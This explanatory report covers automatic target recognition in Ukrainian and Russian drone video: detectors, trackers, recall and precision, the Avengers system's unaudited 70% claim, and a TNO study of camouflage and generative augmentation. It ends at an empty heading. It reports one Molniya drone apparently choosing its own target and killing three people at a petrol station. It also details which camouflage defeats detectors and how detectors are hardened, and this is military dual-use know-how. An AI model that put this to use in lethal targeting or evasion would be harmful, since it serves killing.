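# How camouflage, decoys, darkness and bad weather affect AI target recognition in drone video in Ukraine

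## How software finds targets in drone video, and how it fails

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find and identify military objects in images. Russia and Ukraine both use it on drone video. Servers behind the front run it on video from reconnaissance drones and alert an analyst when something resembles a vehicle or a soldier. Strike drones carry a simpler version on a small onboard computer, which steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming or terrain often cuts the pilot's radio link. Both armies also try to defeat the software with nets, dummy vehicles, smoke, heat-blocking covers and unusual paint. Fog and darkness sometimes prevent it from recognising targets too.

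The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a survey by a Washington research group, found that neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. Both had machine vision, which the institute defines as image recognition that lets a drone memorise a picture of a target and stay locked on to it as it moves. The institute judged that these drones could not tell targets apart on their own, so a person still had to pick one. That is no longer true of every drone. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview in a Ukrainian news outlet, describes a Russian Molniya drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July and killed three people. An analysis of the debris indicated that the drone had chosen the target itself.

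### From camera to alert

The number of pixels that fall on a target limits how well software can recognise it. First-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots fly using video from a nose camera, mostly have cheap wide-angle lenses. If such a camera spreads a 120-degree view over 640 pixels, a seven-metre truck seen side-on from 500 metres is three or four pixels wide. This is consistent with a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement in May 2025, reported by the Institute for the Study of War, that FPV cameras cannot recognise targets at 500 metres. Better optics allow recognition from farther away. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on interviews with Ukrainian officers and companies, gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions.

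The software can run on a strike drone, on a computer beside the camera, or on a server that receives the video by radio. Digital radio links compress the video to save bandwidth, which removes fine detail first. Qi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are*, measured the effect of compression on VisDrone, a public set of drone photographs in which 36% of the labelled objects are smaller than 16 by 16 pixels. Strong compression cut a detector's score on these tiny objects from an already poor 8.72 to 4.58 on a 100-point scale. According to Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision*, low-bitrate video typically still shows that something is moving, but not enough detail to identify it. In tests with road vehicles, *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) found that the H.265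 compression format hurt detection far more than the older H.264.

Many FPV drones still send analog video, which suffers from horizontal bands, flicker and synchronisation errors. In *AnalogDepth*, Amorim and Proença (2026) fed such video to a model that estimates distances, and it treated the bands as structure in the scene. Training the model on ordinary random noise did not help; in one garage sequence, the error rose from 0.399 to 0.414. Training on recorded samples of real interference reduced it to 0.275. They flew indoors and measured distance estimation, so it is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that the same interference affects vehicle detectors in this way.

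The frame goes to the detector, a model trained on thousands of images in which people drew boxes around objects and labelled them. For each candidate object it returns a box, a class name such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Much of the Ukrainian software builds on free detectors such as YOLOv8, according to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*.

A detector produces many weak candidates, and the software discards those that score below a confidence threshold. Qi and colleagues point out that a raw score is not a probability, so 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of being right, and that the meaning of a score varies with the size of the object. Small objects tend to score low even when the detector identifies them correctly. In their experiment, a camera transmitted only the parts of the picture where an onboard detector scored something above 0.25, a standard setting.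 This filtering alone lost 41.5% of the tiny objects, more than compression and the receiving detector's own errors combined. The model may well detect the half-hidden truck but give it a score of 0.2, in which case the software discards it.

Tracking can recover a target that the detector scores low in a single frame. A tracker links boxes from successive frames into one path, and some trackers keep low-scoring boxes that line up with an existing path. Extra frames help less than they would if they were independent, because a net that hides a truck in one frame also hides it in the next. With independent frames, a detector that catches a vehicle in only 30% of them would catch it at least once in ten frames 97% of the time. The detector gets a new chance when the angle changes or the vehicle shows through a gap in the branches.

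A person handles the last step. CSIS found that human operators still did most of the classifying and logging in Vezha, the Ukrainian army's video-streaming platform. Several operators can watch the same stream, and what they log appears on a shared digital map with a screenshot. A family of models called Avengers helps by ranking the streams, so that operators give less attention to a drone over empty fields than to one over a battle. An analyst who looks only at alerts can reject a false alarm (a report of a target where there is none) but can't notice a missed target, because it generates no alert. When a drone selects its own target, as the Molniya apparently did, nobody rejects the false alarms either.

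### Detecting, naming and locking on

Press reports and sales material tend to run together three tasks, which fail for different reasons.

Detection means marking that an object is there, and classification means identifying what it is, broadly or specifically. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that software trained on Ukraine's mostly cheap, analog footage can distinguish a tank from a human, "but not more than that". Telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, remained unsolved. ZIR System, a Ukrainian firm, claims finer classification. It told CSIS that its module distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks, and locks on from 1 km.

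Lock-on software follows a target already selected in the video, and it can do so without identifying the target. CSIS watched a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose FPV module costs $50 to $100. The pilot found a moving truck in a magnified part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square closed around the truck, and one algorithm followed the truck from frame to frame while another flew the drone. The Kyiv Independent compares the basic technique to focus tracking on an ordinary camera.

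The simplest trackers store a patch of pixels and look for the closest match in each new frame. Because the target grows and turns as the drone approaches, the tracker has to keep updating the patch. When something passes in front of the target, the tracker can update the patch with the obstacle instead. *Rethinking Generic Object Tracking Toward Human-Level Perceptual Intelligence* (2026) lists this problem alongside look-alike objects and low resolution. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) shows a good modern tracker losing a white rabbit against an avalanche. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, says that his software recognises the target as an object, so it can keep tracking through shadows and treelines where a tracker that only matches pixels would lose the target.

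The best-known battlefield failure involves the Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives on it). The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locks on to an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The cause is not clear from the video, but a heap of scrap near a vehicle is the sort of look-alike that confuses trackers. The institute also noted that published footage showed Lancets hitting some artillery and rocket launchers, but none attacking camouflaged targets. A year later, the manufacturer who complained about FPV cameras still called the technology "raw" and said it had trouble following moving targets, though it normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

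So a net may keep a howitzer out of an analyst's alerts but do nothing against a pilot who has already spotted it and locked on. For the same reason, hit rates are a poor measure of recognition. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with his product. If that is right, the brigade's drones more often reached the targets their pilots chose, but the figure doesn't measure how often software would have found those targets unaided.

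A fourth, much older technique, image matching, compares the camera view with a stored picture of the target or the terrain. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, traces it to Tomahawk cruise missiles of the 1980s.

### Recall, precision and mAP

If 100 real vehicles appear in a batch of video and the software makes 90 reports, 70 of them correct, it has missed 30 vehicles and raised 20 false alarms. Recall is the share of real targets that the software reports, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. Precision is the share of its reports that are real targets, here 70 out of 90, or 78%.

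Raising the software's confidence threshold increases precision but lowers recall. At a higher threshold, the software might make only 60 reports, 55 of them correct, which would raise precision to 92% and lower recall to 55%. A recall figure is therefore of limited use without the matching precision figure, and this applies to the 70% detection rate reported for Avengers.

Precision also depends on what the drone films. If the same batch included enough extra empty countryside to raise the number of false alarms from 20 to 200, the same detector's precision would fall to 26%, while its recall would stay at 70%. A test on short clips full of tanks will therefore overstate the precision of any system used mostly over empty fields.

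Researchers usually report mean average precision, or mAP. They count a detector's box as correct if it overlaps the true box enough, and a common minimum is 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Researchers then lower the confidence threshold step by step, plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve, which is the average precision for one class. mAP is the mean over all classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. A stricter version averages the result over ten overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95.

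The strict version of mAP can penalise errors that wouldn't matter to a gunner. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) shows a detector that found an armoured vehicle but left the gun barrel out of its box. If the barrel makes up a quarter of the true box, the overlap is 0.75, which passes at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.8. A low mAP is therefore a bad sign, but it can't be converted into the share of vehicles a detector missed.

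### Distribution shift

The same study, by the Dutch institute TNO with European defence firms and research institutes, is about the closest thing to a neutral public test on military vehicles. The team ran eight families of public detectors on 3,316 frames of people and vehicles, including T-72 tanks and self-propelled howitzers, filmed in France and Norway. None of the detectors had trained on this material. On the strict measure, none scored above 10 on small objects seen from the air (under 32 by 32 pixels), while several scored above 50 on large objects.

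The problem is partly size and partly distribution shift, which is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes in use. Liezenga and colleagues saw the effect of this shift when they retrained the models on VisDrone, a set of civilian drone images taken above Chinese cities. At the looser 0.5 overlap, one version of the strongest model, RT-DETR, improved from 17.5 to 27.1 on aerial views but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 on ground views taken from the roadside.

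These scores probably understate what a deployed system can do, since Ukraine trains its software on data from the war. CSIS describes a large labelled military dataset used for Avengers, and a separate test set with tanks in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. The TNO study cannot show how much such data helps, because all of its aerial footage came from a single site and it grouped all vehicles, civilian and military, into one class. It therefore mainly tested whether software could detect a vehicle, rather than identify its type.

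### Five ways to defeat recognition

| Method | Example | Effect on a detector | Effect on lock-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the contrast | Netting in local colours, fog | Misses | Can break it if target and background match closely |
| Cover part of the object | Branches, a treeline | Misses | Often breaks it when the cover passes between camera and target |
| Change the appearance beyond the training images | Stripes, welded-on cages | Misses and wrong names | Probably little |
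| Imitate a target | Inflatable tank | False alarms | A look-alike close by can draw the lock away |
| Compute a pattern against the model | Printed texture | Misses or wrong names, sometimes false alarms | Depends on whether the tracker relies on a similar model |

Lowering an object's contrast and covering part of it both give the detector less evidence. Neither needs to be complete, because a small drop in the object's score can be enough to move it from just above the detection threshold to just below it. The same applies to thermal cameras, which form a picture from the infrared radiation that objects emit, but there the contrast is between warmer and cooler areas.

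Cover harms lock-on more than its effect on any single frame suggests. *CosFly-VLA* (2026), on drones that follow targets through cities, attributes many failures to repeated occlusion rather than to errors while the target is in view. The drone has to keep flying towards a target it cannot see, then find it again. *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026) adds that a tracker's memory of the target becomes outdated during a long absence, so the tracker may fail to find the target again or may lock on to a nearby object instead.

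Changing a vehicle's appearance deliberately creates distribution shift. An expert quoted in Chapple's *Камуфляж «зебри»* (2026) says of Russia's striped trucks that a drone will be less effective if its database has nothing like them. The trick should wear off once the other side has collected and labelled enough pictures of the new look, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers retrain their models often for this reason. It should also do little against lock-on, because the tracker takes the target's appearance, including the stripes, from the pilot's selection. High-contrast stripes might even make the truck easier to follow. This is inferred from how trackers work and needs testing.

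Errors caused by decoys are harder to fix through training. A good dummy tank differs from a real one only in details that a distant camera may not resolve, so a detector that rejects the dummy may also reject real tanks. CSIS says in its summary that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but its chapter on target recognition describes telling real threats from deceptions as one of the most pressing challenges for that software. CSIS gives no error rates for either claim, and the more cautious one seems safer.

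Unlike the other four, computed patterns require the attacker to have the model, or a good enough substitute, to optimise against. A pattern that defeats one detector may have no effect on another.

### Why people and models fail on different images

A person looking at a treeline uses context, such as wheel tracks that end at a bush, a shadow with a straight edge, or knowledge of where a tank could plausibly be parked. A detector relies on whatever visual features separated the classes in training, which may be textures or small shapes that a person would not think to use. But it processes every part of every frame in the same way, and its input includes differences in grey too faint for a person to see on a sunlit screen.

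*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared how many distorted photographs people and models got wrong, and which ones, under 65 conditions, each with one type of distortion at one strength. People's errors were more similar to each other's than to any model's, including models that were as accurate as people. Under heavy blur, people often did better than the models.

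People are no longer generally better than software at seeing through disguises, as they were some years ago. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of artificially distorted images, found the best models equal to or slightly ahead of human observers, and usually ahead where the distortion covered part of the picture or altered its brightness. However, a $70 module on an FPV drone cannot run models that large.

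*Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025) reports that the camouflaged objects its model missed were also hard for people to find, while people could easily recognise the model's false alarms as empty background. This observation comes from one model's failure cases and not a large trial, but it suggests that a human check improves precision much more than recall.

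### Four grades of evidence

Claims about recognition in this war rest on evidence of very different strength.

A measurement, such as the TNO study, counts the software's errors by comparing its output with known correct answers on a stated set of images. Nearly all measurements come from test ranges and public datasets rather than the front, which is their weakness.

An official statement comes from a ministry, an army or a company describing its own product. It may rest on excellent internal data, but outsiders cannot check the figures, and the speaker has something to gain. Some of the figures are forecasts. For example, an official predicted the hit rate of around 80% for AI-guided FPV drones reported in *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters story published by The Christian Science Monitor in November 2024.

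Witness reports are accounts from people who used the system or saw it work, along with combat footage. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, 2026), one Ukrainian user says the AI puts a box around a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not even see. Such reports show that something can happen but are poor evidence of how often it does. RBC-Ukraine gives a more careful example, about The Fourth Law's module. All of the first 10 test launches hit, but only about half of the first 20 combat strikes succeeded, by a pilot's account. Jamming or flying may have caused the failures as much as the vision software did. Crews also cannot always tell whether they hit, because jamming around valuable targets cuts the video, an executive at the drone-software company NORDA Dynamics told Reuters.

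Expert inference is reasoning from how the technology works, or from scattered reports, to what probably happens in the field. Bondar's remark about tanks and humans is an example, as is the claim that stripes confuse a drone whose database lacks them. An inference can deserve more trust than an official percentage published without a method if it rests on a mechanism that someone has measured elsewhere, such as trackers losing a target behind an obstacle.

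## Avengers, Ukraine's recognition system, and its 70% detection rate

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that Avengers, its recognition software for drone video, detects about 70% of enemy equipment. The ministry has not published the test behind this figure or the number of false alarms.

### From roadside cameras to live drone video

A volunteer team started Avengers when the full-scale invasion began in 2022. According to CSIS, they collected video from fixed cameras along main roads, labelled the Russian vehicles in it and trained models to recognise them. The person who pitched the project to officials that April told dev.ua that the Ministry of Digital Affairs was the first to back it and helped promote it to the military.

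After Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, few of their vehicles drove past the cameras, and the models became much less useful. Drone video showed vehicles from other angles, at other sizes and in varying resolution. The team responded by setting common labelling rules and training several small models, each for one kind of footage, such as video from a particular drone. CSIS reports that these were much more accurate than a single general model, but doesn't say by how much.

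Avengers now runs inside Vezha, the live video module of DELTA, the Ukrainian military's shared battlefield map. It ranks live streams and analyses some recordings afterwards. Because computing power is limited, the team reserves the later analysis for low-resolution or high-altitude footage and leaves clear video from low-flying Mavic quadcopters for people to review. *Inside Ukraine's plans to become a global military data hub* (Macaulay, 2026) reports that Avengers also scans strike video to confirm damage, and that the results feed a "cost-per-kill" measure that guides funding for drone units and manufacturers. If the software mistook a wrecked decoy for a tank, the error could affect spending too.

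Ukraine's Ministry of Defence stated in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* on 10 August 2026 that the training data consists of 5 million labelled frames, mostly from DELTA. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. Yurii Myronenko, then a deputy defence minister, told Macaulay that the data came from both daytime and infrared cameras, and that the ministry picked samples to cover different weather and times of day. The number of frames is a poor guide to their variety, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and 5 million frames would be only 46 hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second. The ministry presumably spaces its samples out, but it hasn't said how many separate flights, places or vehicles they cover.

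Selected companies can train their own models on this material through the Avengers Labs platform. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the platform opened to foreign partners in March 2026 and to Ukrainian firms in August, and that up to 12 British defence firms may now use it. Companies submit training and validation code for the platform to run, according to UNITED24 Media, and never receive the footage. A British defence source quoted in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) said the UK was considering the data for both target identification and decision support. Outside developers could therefore test detectors on Ukrainian battlefield video, though none appears to have published a result.

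### The official figures

The ministry has released its figures piecemeal since 2024, and what they count differs from one statement to the next.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 12,000 a week | Enemy vehicles and equipment detected in video from drones and fixed cameras |
| 2025, London Defence Conference | 70%, and 2.2 seconds per item | Enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams |
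| 2025, Defense Tech Valley summit, Lviv | Over 50,000 streams a month | Video from fixed-wing drones along the front |
| 10 August 2026 | 70%, and over 100,000 streams a month | "All enemy targets", in video from drones generally |
| Later in 2026 | 70%, and 2.2 seconds per item | Enemy equipment shown in Vezha streams |

The weekly count appeared in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops detect 12,000 targets weekly with help of AI* (2024). The ministry gave the two sets of 2025 figures in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* and *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*, and the last set in *Smart weapons*.

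The reported detection rate stayed at 70% between 2025 and late 2026, although the ministry kept adding data. The figure may be an old measurement, since UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*, published in October 2026, still traces it to the 2025 announcement. Alternatively, the models may have improved while the targets became harder to find, or the team may set the confidence threshold to keep false alarms tolerable and accept whatever recall results.

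The change from "equipment" to "all enemy targets" could matter a lot, because a soldier covers far fewer pixels than a tank, so finding 70% of all targets would be harder than finding 70% of vehicles. The later release went back to "equipment", so the August wording is probably just loose. Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, written by the ministry, uses the phrase "recognize and classify", which is a stricter standard. If the software correctly names 88% of the vehicles it finds, it has to find about 80% of all vehicles to both find and correctly name 70%.

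The 2.2-second figure is also ambiguous. Digital State UA says "in as little as 2.2 seconds", which suggests a best case, while the other statements give it as the normal time. The ministry does not say when the timing starts. If it starts when a vehicle comes into view, a truck at 40 km/h covers 24 metres before the alert. That delay is acceptable for an analyst, but the software might miss a truck that crosses a gap in the trees in one second.

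The 12,000 detections a week would add up to more than 600,000 a year. That far exceeds the number of vehicles Russia has at the front, so the count must include many repeat sightings. UNITED24 Media mentions only "thousands of potential targets each month" across roughly 50,000 streams, which may be a count of separate targets. A count of detections can't show how many targets the software missed.

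### Camouflage, fog and darkness

Digital State UA makes the boldest official claim, that Avengers "can detect camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow, or low light". That wording would be true even if the system had done so only once, in light fog. The ministry's more modest 2024 release, *Kateryna Chernohorenko*, named after the deputy minister it quotes, said that further training was improving detection in difficult settings, such as forests where tanks are camouflaged. The August 2026 release adds that the system helps identify targets both day and night.

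The claim about night is the most plausible of these, because the training data includes infrared video and thermal cameras work without light. But even if Avengers works at night, it could miss many more targets than by day. CSIS lists fog, rain, snow and night operations among the conditions that can make both optical and infrared sensors significantly less effective.

The Avengers team can check its claim about camouflage because its test set includes hidden and netted tanks. It presumably knows how recall on those tanks compares with recall on tanks in the open, but it has published neither figure.

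A single average can hide a large gap between the detection rates for exposed and concealed vehicles. Suppose 80% of the vehicles in the video stand in the open and 20% sit under nets or in fog. If the software finds 80% of the exposed vehicles and 30% of the concealed ones, it finds 70% overall. It also finds 70% overall if it detects 72.5% of the exposed vehicles and 60% of the concealed ones. A crew deciding whether a net is worth the trouble needs to know which case is closer to the truth.

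### 70% of what?

Calculating recall requires knowing the total number of targets, and the ministry doesn't say how it gets that number. Most likely it compares the software's output with video that people have labelled, or with what operators logged in Vezha. Either way, the total includes only vehicles that a person noticed.

This makes the figure a poor measure of how well the software detects well-camouflaged vehicles. Suppose 100 vehicles stand in the filmed area, labellers notice 60 of them, and the software finds 42 of those 60 and no others. Its recall is 70%, but it has found only 42% of the vehicles that were there. A camouflaged howitzer that both the labeller and the software miss doesn't lower the score. Catching such cases would take other evidence of what was in the field, such as a later ground search or a second sensor.

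The meaning of the 70% figure also depends on whether the ministry counts vehicles or single frames. If each vehicle appeared in ten frames, and the software's chance of spotting it in each frame were independent, a detection rate of only 11% per frame would be enough to find 70% of vehicles at least once. Real frames are not independent, so the per-frame rate would have to be higher, but it could still be well below 70%.

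The choice of footage could raise or lower the detection rate. Pilots tend to circle and zoom in on targets they have already found, which makes the targets easier for the software to recognize. Fixed-wing drones often film from higher up, so vehicles look smaller and are harder to detect. If the 70% comes mostly from fixed-wing footage, it is a better result than the same rate on close-up video.

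Without a false alarm rate, a 70% detection rate could describe an excellent detector or one that raises so many false alarms that analysts soon learn to ignore it. The Avengers team seems to measure false alarms, since CSIS says that the validation set helps to assess them, but CSIS gives no rate for Avengers. It does give a false positive rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound.

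Decoys complicate both recall and precision. For an artillery crew, a box around an inflatable tank is a false alarm. But if the person who labelled the frame also mistook it for a real tank, the box counts as a correct detection and may raise the official figure. The ministry doesn't say whether its labellers mark known decoys separately.

There is no human baseline either. If operators working alone would notice half of the vehicles, 70% is a considerable improvement, but if they would notice 90%, the software mainly saves labour. Even a weak system can be worth having. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, said of military AI that "in many cases 20 percent is good enough" in *The revolution that wasn't*, an early 2024 article in Breaking Defense.

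No one outside the system has audited the ministry's numbers, according to the trade publication DroneXL (2026). The ministry's *Independent assessment confirms DELTA remains compliant with all cybersecurity standards after scaling* reports a successful outside review that included Avengers, but the experts checked more than 160 information security requirements, not how well the software detects targets.

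### Are people or machines easier to fool?

CSIS and Breaking Defense give opposite answers, and neither is writing about Avengers in particular.

The CSIS findings concern recognition on board the drones, where the average recognition range in combat has grown from 300 metres to 1 km. Through the same lens, a vehicle at 1 km covers about one-eleventh as many pixels as it does at 300 metres, so better cameras or zoom probably account for part of the gain. CSIS doesn't say how often recognition succeeds at these distances. A drone may recognise a tank at 1 km on some approaches and need to come much closer on others, especially if the tank is under a net.

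CSIS argues that AI can counter decoys and camouflage because software doesn't tire and picks up subtle distinctions that people miss. The argument is reasonable for camouflage, since an analyst at the end of a long shift could miss a faint outline under a net. It is weaker for decoys, because a good one looks so much like the real thing.

Breaking Defense reports that fake HIMARS rocket launchers and radars routinely trick Russian drone operators, and that machine-vision algorithms "have proven even easier to deceive". It cites no test or source for the claim about algorithms. The article is mainly about how AI drones had failed to make a visible difference by early 2024. Its chief example is the Lancet, whose published videos had stopped showing a "target locked" message, which led the journalist David Hambling to conclude that Russia had withdrawn the software. Three specialists found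 this plausible, but nobody could confirm it. Even if Hambling was right, the performance of software on a Lancet's small computer in 2024 is weak evidence of what server software can do in late 2026.

Both judgements could be partly right. Software may well be better than a tired analyst at finding vehicles under nets but worse at identifying dummies, which a person can sometimes rule out from context, such as a lack of wheel tracks. Neither publication includes the data needed to confirm this.

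### Two tests outside Ukraine

Liezenga and colleagues measured the accuracy of other detection software as part of a European project called STORE. The best off-the-shelf detector, a large version of RT-DETR, reached an average precision of 29.3 at the looser overlap requirement of 0.5. On aerial views alone, the best score was 27.1. On those views, YOLOv8, a common starting point for Ukrainian developers, scored at most 13.6 as supplied and 18.4 after retraining on civilian drone images.

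An average precision of 29.3 and a detection rate of 70% could describe the same detector, so the two figures don't show that Avengers is more than twice as good. Average precision depends on false alarms as well as misses. For example, a detector whose precision stays at 43% until it has found 70% of the targets, and which then finds no more, has an average precision of 30.

Unlike the STORE detectors, Avengers was trained on the kind of footage it has to analyse, and Liezenga and colleagues consider such training still crucial. Their study also provides little evidence about detection from drones in winter, because its snowy footage came from ground cameras in Norway and all 654 aerial frames came from a milder site in France.

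The second test did use video from Ukraine. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a general image-and-text model on 289 images of vehicles from three public videos, without training it for the task. The model sorted the vehicles into types such as armoured personnel carriers, military trucks and self-propelled artillery. It was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second, which was of low quality, and 88% on the third.

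These percentages measure only how well the model named vehicles, because the researchers had already cropped each image to a vehicle. The test therefore did not measure how often the model would overlook a target or raise a false alarm over an empty field. The videos were also public, so the model's developers may have included them in its training data, which would inflate the percentages.

The gap in accuracy between the videos is more useful than any of the three scores. Accuracy across all 289 images was about 78%, but the model got more than half of one video wrong. Snow doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The model named every vehicle correctly in two small groups of images with snow in their descriptions, 41 images in all, and its accuracy was 79% in a larger snowy group of 61. Three videos are too few to generalise from, but in these, poor image quality reduced accuracy much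 more than a white background did.

Alblas and colleagues were testing a way to automatically group a model's errors by cause, a breakdown the 70% figure lacks. The method worked fairly well on dog photographs with artificial rain, snow and blur. On the Ukrainian images, it mostly separated one video from another, and its description of the worst group included silhouette, colour, angle, background and lighting but not the low quality of the footage. For now, breaking down Avengers' results by weather and camouflage would probably require people to label those conditions by hand. The team already has a start, since its labelling guidelines cover resolution and season.

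## Netting, branches and multispectral covers in a controlled test

The Avengers team has not published how much camouflage lowers its detection rate, but in September 2026 researchers at TNO and Radboud University measured the effect on a different detector. They trained it on photographs of military vehicles without camouflage, then tested it on vehicles under branches, nets and multispectral covers. Its score on the strict measure fell from 86.6 to 56.8 mAP (Stein, Eker et al., 2026, *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*).

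### Seven vehicles under cover

The detector was GroundingDINO, a public model that searches a picture for objects described in a text prompt. It had already been trained on millions of general images, and the team trained it further on 360 photographs, 24 for each of 15 classes of military vehicle. They ran this training three times with different random seeds and averaged the scores.

The team collected the test pictures of camouflaged vehicles from public websites and found them for only seven of the 15 classes: the Leopard 2, M1A2 and T-90 tanks, the PzH 2000 and M109 self-propelled howitzers, the CV90 infantry fighting vehicle and the Fennek scout car. Of the 303 pictures, 93 show vehicles under foliage, 141 under netting and 69 under multispectral covers. The 86.6 figure comes from another 190 pictures of the same seven classes without camouflage.

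Most of the photographs are close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicle is usually easy to see despite its cover. Identifying its type is harder, because six of the seven classes have a hull, turret, barrel and tracks, and a few branches can hide the details that distinguish them. The 30-point fall therefore probably reflects misidentified vehicles more than missed ones. Some of it may also come from bounding boxes that fit poorly around vehicles with ragged edges. The study doesn't separate these errors.

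How much a wrong label matters depends on how it is used. An analyst who gets a "tank" alert for a netted howitzer will look at the picture anyway, and lock-on doesn't need a label. But a drone that chooses its own targets from a list of classes could attack the wrong object or ignore a real target. Confusing a Leopard with a T-90, the only Russian vehicle among the seven, would be worse because the drone could attack its own side.

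### Why branches did more damage than multispectral covers

The detector scored 54.1 on foliage, 60.4 on netting and 75.4 on multispectral covers. Stein and colleagues attribute the differences to shape. Branches and nets hide parts of the vehicle and break up its outline, which disrupts the edges that detectors rely on. A multispectral cover changes the vehicle's surface but mostly follows its shape, so the contours remain visible.

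This explanation is sensible, but the team did not test it separately. They used the pictures as they found them and did not control how much of each vehicle was covered, so the six-point gap between foliage and netting could simply be due to heavier cover in the foliage pictures.

The multispectral score is not directly comparable with the other two, because the team found pictures for only four of the seven classes: the Fennek, M1A2, CV90 and Leopard 2. Those four are probably easier to tell apart. Both howitzers are missing, so the detector can't lose points by confusing one with the other. The Fennek, a wheeled scout car that looks little like the rest, counts for a quarter of the multispectral score but only a seventh of the others. The reported loss of about 11 points from multispectral covers compares four classes under covers with seven without. The study gives no uncamouflaged score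 for the four alone.

Ordinary photographs also show only part of what these covers do, since armies use them to reduce a vehicle's heat signature as well.

If the paper's claim about shape is correct, how a crew hangs a net may matter as much as its colour. A net propped away from the hull on poles, with the barrel covered, should make a vehicle harder for a detector to recognise than the same net pulled tight. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

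### Adding camouflage to the training pictures

The obvious remedy is to train the detector on pictures of camouflaged vehicles, but these are scarce. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026) describes military image collections as often small and sensitive, with little variety in public sources. Stein and colleagues made their own pictures instead.

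The researchers gave the 360 training photographs to an image-editing model with written instructions to add foliage, netting or a multispectral cover and leave the vehicle and the scene unchanged. For variety, the foliage included hay and moss as well as branches, and the netting included tarpaulin and hessian. This produced 1,080 edited pictures, three for each original.

Each edited picture kept its original's class name. GroundingDINO drew a new box around the vehicle, and the researchers corrected its mistakes by eye. They then mixed edited and original pictures in different proportions and trained a detector on each mix. The mix of one quarter edited and three quarters original pictures worked best overall, and it required repeating each original nine times. None of the mixes included pictures of real camouflaged vehicles.

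The team tried two editing models with publicly available weights, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2 Dev. For comparison, they also trained a detector on photographs with plain black bars placed at a random angle, covering 20% to 40% of the picture. The bars hid parts of the vehicle but looked nothing like camouflage, so the team could measure how much of any gain came just from training on partly hidden objects.

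| Added to the training pictures | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux camouflage | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen camouflage | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen camouflage | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
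| Fine-tuned Qwen camouflage, half of all pictures | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

Altered pictures made up a quarter of the training mix except in the last row.

Qwen's pictures raised the total from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss caused by camouflage. The detector did no worse on vehicles in the open. Black bars alone raised the total to 62.6, so a good part of the gain did not depend on realism. The bars achieved more than half of Qwen's gain on netting but less than a quarter on foliage, which suggests that the detector also had to learn what a vehicle looks like with leaves on it. Combining the bars with Qwen's pictures also gave 69.9.

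Flux did slightly worse than the black bars overall. The researchers noticed that it often ignored parts of the prompt and drew camouflage more sharply than the photograph underneath. They suspected that the detector was learning to spot this sharpness, but blurring the pictures did not help. Their best guess is that Qwen preserved the vehicle's geometry better and drew more convincing camouflage than Flux did.

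When the detector trained only on pictures edited with Flux, its score fell to 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on uncamouflaged ones. According to the paper, it had learned flaws in the edited images that real photographs don't contain. Training only on Qwen's pictures did much less harm, but the score on camouflaged vehicles was still 54.9, slightly lower than without them.

### Where the remedy failed

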